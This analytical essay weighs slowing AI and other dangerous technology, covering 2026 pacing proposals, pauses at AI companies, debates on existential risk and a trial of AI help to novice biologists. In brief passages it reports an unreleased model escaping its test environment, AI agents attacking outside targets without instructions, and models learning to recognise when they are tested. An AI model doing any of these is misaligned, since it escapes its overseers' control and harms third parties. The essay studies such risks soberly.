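Moral change is slower still if it depends mainly on raising children differently. Suppose schools begin teaching five-year-olds in a new way, people vote from the age of 18 to about 78, and every age group is the same size. The first of these pupils will be able to vote after 13 years, and people taught the new way will make up half the electorate about 30 years after that. Adults can also change their minds, but a two-year pause would end before the first pupils turned eight.

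The best time for a delay also depends on its purpose. Safety researchers want the delay to come when they have a powerful system to study, but a society that needs forty years to improve its morals should start the delay long before anyone can build such a system. Amodei's case for a two-year delay is therefore not by itself a reason to accept a forty-year one, and if humanity is too immature for superintelligence, two years is unlikely to be enough.

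### A letter, two pauses and a plan

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories thought the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole AI frontier deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

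The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter's signers did not ask for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the letter as a request to prepare for coordination without changing speed yet. That makes it easier to defend than a ban, because a government can build the means to verify a slowdown and still decide not to use them, but if it waits until it needs them, it may be too late.

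Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

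Amodei published his plan the same month. He gave two reasons for it: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without instructions to do so. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so, without halting training. The plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
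2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Altman agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse by customers, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

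President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. By the autumn, the two leading American companies supported pacing in principle, but neither of the governments that the third step most depends on had accepted it.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after further security breaches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported around the start of December that it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

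### The November proposals

Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while the law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

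A fixed wait slows runaway progress much more than ordinary progress. Suppose a company takes 180 days to develop each model. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 8 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 50 per cent longer. If AI then cuts the development time to ten days, the 14-day wait more than doubles the cycle, to 24 days, and the 90-day wait makes it ten times as long, at 100 days. The 90-day rule would therefore be a real barrier to an intelligence explosion, while the 14-day rule would still allow about fifteen new models a year.

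OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system might be out of people's control if it were far beyond human understanding. Webtekno points out that, unlike Amodei, they suggest no way to enforce the limits.

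OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends tracking how well a model predicts text or code. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *n* tokens in the test, the score is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

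This is the *log-perplexity*, and a lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and a score of 0.70 means about 50 per cent.

According to OpenAI figures reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Models that scored below 0.8 gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

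A limit of this kind addresses a weakness of fixed-length pauses, which may end before researchers have solved anything. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. The score also does not capture improvements from letting a model reason for longer, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its system much more dangerous.

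### If rivals carry on

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose it is a year ahead and drops to half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after two years, but the leader has made only one year's progress in that time, so slowing down has delayed the frontier by a year. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would catch up after one year and the delay would be the same. Bostrom puts present leads at only a few months, so Amodei's year or two would require several companies to slow down together.

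Companies may find it hard to agree to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing while the others slow down, so each would break an agreement even if it knew the others would keep it, and only a penalty could change that. But if the companies' leaders fear the technology as much as they say, each may prefer that everybody slows down, and race only because it doesn't trust the others. They would then need proof that the others are slowing down more than they would need penalties, and evaluators inside each company could provide it. Amodei's first step would help in this second case, but it would do little to restrain a company that wanted to win.

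The evaluators also need real access. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

China is a harder case than a rival company. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and better protecting models from theft. These measures could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown. They could also persuade Chinese leaders that pacing is a way to keep them behind, making his third step harder. thezvi thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

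Tomasik considered the same objection in 2013. He accepted that matters could be slightly worse if China came to control the future, but he thought the worldwide pace of technological development mattered more. He added that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so if it slowed down, others would feel less pressure to keep up. He was more worried that cautious people would slow down while reckless ones did not, leaving the reckless to decide how everyone uses the technology.

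The history of the atomic bomb offers some support to both sides. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them, so perfect secrecy would have gained the United States little time. But he notes that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and kept working after Germany's defeat.

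### Research that serves both sides

Von Neumann objected that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Amodei's case for pacing partly confirms this, because it relies on studying the models that have become dangerous. Education and better forecasting pose the same difficulty for Tomasik, because they could spread wisdom but also speed up technology or help armies.

Steering can still help when the same research advances both weapons and defences. Suppose a research programme brings a weapon forward by one year and the defence against it by three. The programme helps the people who want the weapon, but it shortens the unprotected period by two years. The difficulty is estimating both effects before the research is done. This is easier for an air filter, which hardly helps anyone to make a pathogen, than for a new way of training AI.

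A slowdown would seem less necessary if AI could do much of the safety research. Pachocki expects AI to help but doubts that safety work will keep up if AI also speeds up the early training that gives models most of their ability. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances in that training could come as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when people are testing them.

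### Time that people could waste

A pause has little value if researchers spend it waiting for permission to continue, so OpenAI's decision in August to move resources to safety was at least as important as the pause. Pachocki's milestones would give developers a reason to keep working on safety, since they could not go further until they met them. But a company that judges its own success will be tempted to declare it early, so the outside evaluators would also have to judge whether the milestones had been met.

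Conditions may also get worse during a delay. Tomasik mentions a possible second Cold War, between the United States and China, which could make AI more dangerous if it arrived later. This risk grows with the length of the delay, from small over six weeks to serious over forty years. Those who want time for moral change would have to keep the peace throughout the delay.

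## The case against the idea of a race

Those who favour delay, moral development or a protective superintelligence all hope to bring humanity through a dangerous period into a safer one. Critics doubt this for three reasons. Greater wisdom might never make the world safe enough to end the dangerous period. Wealth and technology might provide protection as they grow, in which case power isn't simply growing faster than restraint. And some of the proposed remedies might be more dangerous than the weapons they are supposed to control.

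### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad supposes, as pessimists do, that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each century. He argues that reducing such a risk is often less important when the risk is higher, contrary to what many people assume, because a civilisation in constant danger has little future to protect.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

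Suppose people reduce the risk by a tenth, for this century only. If the risk was 20 per cent, their chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting this one, so the gain is 2 per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect fifty centuries' worth of value, so the gain is the same. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century as well would bring the total gain to only five-ninths of a century.

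The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level, *s*. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the gain is

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first part is the extra value they can expect during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds the value of one century. The second part comes from their better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. With two dangerous centuries at 20 per cent and a risk of 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. (The paper's text says 160, but its formula and table both give 16. The figure of 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01 per cent.)

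| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should try hard to stay alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

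Thorstad makes this argument without disputing the pessimists' estimate of the danger. Even a tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, and he allows that some precautions may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them. He is arguing against the view that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty. People who also think the risk is high can hold that view only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

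### How much wisdom would be enough?

Sagan and Ord expect growing wisdom to end the time of perils. Thorstad objects that neither explains what becoming wise would involve, why we should expect wisdom to increase dramatically, or how it would lower the risk so far and so soon. The pessimists think risk is high because of new technology, and future technology will probably be much more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Wisdom would have to cut the risk two-hundredfold, from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while weapons kept improving.

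He tests two of the virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire, starting with unity. A united humanity would care about the safety of all its members, whereas each country now cares mainly about its own citizens. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect if it merged with all the others, and China or India less than seven times as many. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to the smaller country's government, which is far less than the pessimists need.

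This counts only the people whom a government wants to protect. Unity would also remove some dangers. In the "safe first strike" case, two powers attack because each fears the other, and a single power would have nobody to fear. The effects of different virtues might also multiply. If unity made humanity twenty times safer and another virtue made it ten times safer, together they could provide the whole two-hundredfold improvement. Thorstad accepts that some combination might be enough, but says nobody has made the case in detail.

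The second virtue is patience. Some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and these reforms have made governments pay more attention to climate change. He doubts that such reforms could bring about great sacrifices for people in the distant future, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. This is a good objection to relying on patience alone, though people may accept a precaution that requires little sacrifice for their own sake and protect later generations without intending to.

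Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle other planets. Thorstad replies that this would mainly protect people from natural hazards such as asteroids, which account for a tiny part of the risk Ord estimates. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars as well.

In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. He says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. Some readers objected that AI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils, so he had left the strongest argument unanswered. Another reader replied that a paper should have one subject, and that the idea of a godlike, well-behaved AI is unproven. Leaving AI out is reasonable in a test of whether wisdom could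 end the danger, but it means the paper offers little against the AI-first strategy, whose supporters already doubt that wisdom will grow in time.

Other readers questioned the assumption that risk stays constant after the dangerous centuries. If the risk kept halving instead, as in the quarry town, humanity might never suffer a catastrophe, and the expected value of the future would have no limit. But anyone who relies on this has to explain why the risk would keep falling.

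### Can a rich society buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an explanation in a 2020 working paper on existential risk and growth, starting from an idea in environmental economics. A poor country pollutes more as it industrialises. Once its people are rich, another car adds little to their happiness and they have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they spend more on protecting it. Economists call this rise and fall of pollution as income grows the environmental Kuznets curve.

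In his model, as Thorstad describes it, some workers produce ordinary goods and others produce safety. Each group's output depends on how many workers it has and how good its technology is. If *C* is the output of ordinary goods and *H* the output of safety, the risk of existential catastrophe at time *t* is

*δ*ₜ = *δ* × *C*ₜ^*ε* × *H*ₜ^(−*β*)

where *δ*, *ε* and *β* are constants. Consumption increases the risk and safety reduces it. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, while doubling consumption and quadrupling safety cuts it in half.

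As people get richer, they gain less from extra goods and have more to lose by dying, so the best policy is to move more and more workers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under this policy, risk may rise for several centuries but can then fall exponentially towards zero. The time of perils is the period when risk peaks. Humanity would have a real chance of surviving for billions of years if extra goods lose their value quickly enough and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it.

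Clancy (2024) points out in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that faster growth could make humanity safer. Suppose a society will make safety its priority once it is four times richer. At 2 per cent growth this takes 70 years, and at 4 per cent it takes 35. If the slow path carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and the fast path 0.3 per cent, the total risk is about 13 per cent on the slow path and 10 per cent on the fast one. But if doubling the growth rate more than doubles the yearly risk, the slow path is safer.

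Rich countries appear to have begun spending more on safety. Clancy notes that health accounts for a growing share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. This is only weak evidence about existential risk. A family that pays for cancer treatment benefits directly, but a country that pays to prevent a global plague also protects everyone else, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

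Thorstad likewise objects that Aschenbrenner's result holds only if societies divide their resources in the best way. He also has two doubts about the model. First, it makes consumption the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, especially AI and engineered pathogens. Replacing consumption with technology wouldn't necessarily give the same result, because technology helps to produce both goods and safety. Second, some protective technologies are dangerous. A society that learns to deflect asteroids away from the Earth also learns to deflect them towards it, so Ord thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea. Thorstad still considers the model one of the best arguments for a time of perils. It explains how a wise society might become safe, but we still need a reason to think actual societies will be that wise.

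### Antidotes and a head start

Scientific progress gives attackers new weapons, but it also gives defenders new tools, even without deliberate spending on safety. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online reply to Bostrom, argues that faster progress in general can therefore reduce risk. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could counter bioterrorism without anyone having to watch every laboratory. If every dangerous invention has a countermeasure like these, faster progress shortens the wait for it.

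In the earlier example, a pathogen arrived ten years before the defence against it, and the chance of a release in between was about 18 per cent. If all research goes twice as fast, the unprotected period lasts five years and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. At half speed, it lasts twenty years and the chance rises to 33 per cent. This is a strong argument against slowing everything equally, but not against delaying only the pathogen. The argument also assumes that a defence exists and that people can make and distribute it faster too. A government that takes three years to approve and deliver a vaccine may still take three years after scientists have learned to design one in a week.

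Clancy gives a reason to think defenders will usually be ahead. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do usually have to work in small groups and can't recruit openly. New technologies tend to be expensive and difficult at first, so governments and large companies can use them years before small groups can. The atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons.

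Suppose the number of available technologies grows by a fraction *g* each year, and small groups get each one *T* years after large groups. Large groups then have (1 + *g*)^*T* times as many technologies as small groups. With a delay of 20 years, they have about 1.5 times as many if *g* is 2 per cent, and 2.2 times as many if it is 4 per cent. Faster science therefore gives large groups a bigger advantage. AI could reduce this advantage by helping small groups to use advanced methods sooner. If AI gave small groups half of the technologies they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio of 2.2 would fall to about 1.4.

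But more technologies don't help if none of them stops a particular pathogen. The argument also assumes that only small groups attack. States own today's nuclear weapons, and a first strike would be an attack by one large, well-equipped power on another.

### What faster science costs

Clancy spends most of his report on the more practical question of whether it is good to speed up science if this also helps people engineer deadly viruses. He compares the present course with one in which science stops for a year. The pause would delay the danger by a year, but people would lose the health and income that a year's research would have brought them.

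He introduces the idea with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science exposes both of them to an extra year of danger, in which each has a chance *d* of dying from an engineered pandemic. Only the grandchild benefits from the research, because he estimates that discoveries take about 74 years to improve average lives around the world, whereas a virus could spread in weeks. If *x* and *y* are the proportional gains in the grandchild's lifetime welfare from higher income and better health, science is worth the danger when

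2*d* < *x* + *y*

He estimates *x* at 0.125 per cent and *y* at 0.261 per cent, so *d* must be below about 0.2 per cent a year. In his fuller models, the limit is 0.13 to 0.15 per cent.

He estimates *d* from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in short-term forecasting) debated their predictions. He calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021 per cent a year, and the experts' answers 0.0385 per cent. For comparison, Covid-19 added about 0.1 per cent in 2021. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the limit, so by this measure science does much more good than harm.

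Extinction makes the question much harder. The experts' forecasts also imply a roughly 0.023 per cent annual risk of human extinction from engineered viruses. At that level of risk, a pause is the better choice if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. The superforecasters estimate a risk more than a hundred times lower, so the future would have to be worth about 20,000 to 100,000 such years to justify a pause.

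Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right than the experts. In the tournament, the people who best predicted what others would say also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. He gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50 per cent chance that the danger still depends on future science, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would fail to bring solutions sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

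That is a low figure, but he acknowledges that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others. He therefore recommends pursuing both faster science and protection against catastrophe, as separate goals. His model covers only biological dangers, and the forecasts it uses predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

He is also hopeful because new dangers tend to prompt more research. American public funding for research on infectious disease jumped during the AIDS epidemic and again when officials began to prepare for bioterrorism. In 2020, about 4–5% of new scientific papers were about covid-19. Scientists can respond like this only if humanity survives the first attack, but the forecasters thought humanity was much more likely to survive an engineered pandemic than to be wiped out by one.

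### A trend that nobody has plotted

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive. He has never seen a data series that shows this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes, the examples that many people in the technology world cite for it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Sandberg found, however, that an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

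One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. A more basic difficulty is that the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns future inventions, which may not continue any earlier trend. Someone who had plotted the power of bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Hanson's challenge is therefore a good reply to people who say the danger from small groups is already growing, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who makes no such claim.

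### The dangers of a world policeman

The most extreme protective measure Bostrom describes would have everyone on Earth wear a device that records what they do, and AI would search the recordings for signs of an attack. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a world government with such powers would increase existential risk.

According to the essay, states have come closer than anyone else to devastating civilisation. The Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government that needed total control would have a reason to kill or imprison its opponents, who would have no other country to flee to. It would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new centres of power. If it did this for ever, humanity would lose most of its potential,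 which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Such a government might also develop the technologies it banned. It would want nuclear weapons to deter rebellion, and powerful AI to watch its citizens. Every ambitious faction would try to take it over, and one success would put all these powers into the wrong hands. Even without a takeover, it might use its powers badly. Governments often keep subsidising fossil fuels when they could easily stop, for example, because the subsidies benefit well-organised groups.

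In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader replied that Bostrom does not call for this kind of surveillance in general. He thinks it would be necessary if a single malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions. He also says that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is, and he discusses the drawbacks of both.

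Both sides are therefore comparing extreme possibilities. Hanson warns that this is a poor basis for policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. It is hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against the unlikely ones it would cause. He would rather make governments more competent first, so that stronger government would bring its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

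The essay accepts that moderate measures could help, such as international agreements and inspections for the most dangerous technologies. Such measures have restrained nuclear weapons. The essay argues convincingly against a world police state, but that argument doesn't make a dangerous invention less likely. If Bostrom's worst case is real, moderate measures may fail and extreme ones may be disastrous.

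### A century of alarms

Wells warned of catastrophe in 1920, Russell in 1924, Einstein in 1945 and Sagan in 1994, yet civilisation has survived. A sceptic might say we should take less notice of a warning that people have repeated for a hundred years.

The record of these warnings is better than it looks. The Second World War began nineteen years after Wells described the race between education and catastrophe, and it killed tens of millions of people. Einstein expected civilisation to survive an atomic war. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100, which is still more than seventy years away. Some warnings may also have persuaded governments to negotiate, and so helped to prevent what they described.

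Survival is still some evidence about the level of risk. Suppose that in 1945 we had thought a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent equally likely. The chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would be about 44 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower. Having survived, we should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 32 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent a year would have left less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving this long, so we can nearly rule it out. But Ord's estimate of one in six per century is only about 0.2 per cent a year, and surviving 81 years at that level is hardly surprising.

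However, only survivors can make this calculation. If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be here to say that the warnings were right. Survival still seems to be some evidence that the risk was low, just as a patient who wakes up after an operation has a reason to think it was fairly safe, even though she could not have observed her own death. Some people conclude instead that survival is no evidence at all, since anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, however great the risk was. The comparison with the patient is imperfect because she existed before the operation, whereas most people alive today were born after 1945, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

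The difficulty is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If a catastrophe had killed 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the survivors could have recorded it. No such catastrophe has happened since 1945, which is real evidence against a high yearly risk from the weapons that existed in those years. It is much weaker evidence about engineered pathogens and advanced AI, which are recent or not yet built.

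## Is the power to destroy spreading?

Survival since 1945 is mostly evidence about old weapons. To judge the newer dangers, we have to ask how much harm people could do and how many people could do it. The two can move in opposite directions. If ten states with 5,000 warheads each cut their arsenals to 500, and ten other states then build 500 each, the world's total falls from 50,000 to 10,000, but twice as many governments could start a nuclear war.

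### Fewer warheads, more nuclear states

Real arsenals have followed a milder version of this pattern. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83 per cent, to about 12,187, with most of the fall in the 1990s. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and nine states now have them.

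The most harm one state could cause has probably fallen by much less than 83 per cent. A state with 5,000 warheads and 500 targets can aim ten at each target. If it gives up 4,000 warheads, it can still aim two at each. Kristensen and colleagues also warn against comparing today's total with those of the 1950s, because today's forces are far more capable.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number available for military use rose from 9,614 in January 2025 to 9,745 a year later. Russia accounts for 91 of the extra 131, largely because the researchers revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about ten each. Usable arsenals have therefore grown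 little so far, though Kristensen and Korda expect the growth to speed up. They also say governments are becoming more secretive, which makes all these figures less certain.

Most of the power to destroy remains with two countries. The United States and Russia have about 83 per cent of the usable nuclear warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

Weapons can also become more dangerous while their number stays the same. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) discusses the possibility that AI could help a state find an enemy's hidden launch sites or disable the enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack. Either would bring the world closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike". For now, according to Kristensen and Korda, observers assume that nuclear forces use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance and training.

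### Why so few states have the bomb

Physicists published the discovery of fission before the Second World War, but would-be bomb makers still need material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, by researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, explains why both are hard to get. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons require, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually to over 90 per cent for weapon-grade uranium. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and another plant has to separate it from the used fuel.

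A small group could hardly build a plant to make bomb material unnoticed, so it would have to steal or buy the material. The bomb in Bostrom's story, by contrast, is made from glass, metal and a battery. Russia and the United States, which already have the bomb, hold about 93 per cent of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

The difficulty of getting fissile material is a weaker barrier for governments. The appendix lists fourteen countries with significant enrichment facilities, and six of them have no nuclear weapons, though not all six are producing enriched uranium. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than the United States has available for weapons. All of it is under international safeguards or monitoring, and France and Britain store most of it, but a lack of material isn't what keeps Japan from having a bomb. Israel may also have obtained about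 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium illicitly from the United States in or before 1965.

Iran shows how quickly outsiders can lose track of nuclear material. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran then shut inspectors out of its main sites. In November 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not verify where the uranium was or what condition it was in, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. So the attacks, whatever they destroyed, left other governments knowing less about the most important ingredient of a nuclear weapon. Iran denies wanting a weapon,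 and the agency's lack of information isn't evidence that it has built one.

New reactors could weaken the barrier further. Some small reactor designs would use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. Most regulations treat only uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons, but studies suggest that some uranium below that level could also make a practical weapon.

Even so, nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Five states tested one in the first nineteen years of the nuclear age, and only three more have done so in the sixty-two years since. (Israel has never confirmed a test.) The danger from nuclear weapons comes mainly from a few governments with very large arsenals, so the many-hands calculation barely applies to it.

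### A trial with 153 beginners

Biology has no close equivalent of fissile material. Viruses copy themselves, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have equipment that could be used for good or harm. Lack of skill has been a larger barrier than lack of materials or equipment. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone warned that AI might make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens "with relatively little expertise and readily available materials". Language models have since beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but passing a written test doesn't show that someone can do the laboratory work.

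*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day trying to complete five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used to carry genes into cells.

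The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

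Only nine people completed all three, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, but a modest benefit is most likely. People with AI also got further before failing. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who grew cells successfully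 did so about six days sooner.

The models were better at giving instructions than at the details of assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People learn what healthy cells look like, or how to keep a sample clean, more easily by watching someone than by reading a description. The internet alone was more helpful than the researchers had expected. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill thought to depend on personal teaching. The trial measured what AI added to the internet, which had already spread some of the skill.

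### What the trial leaves open

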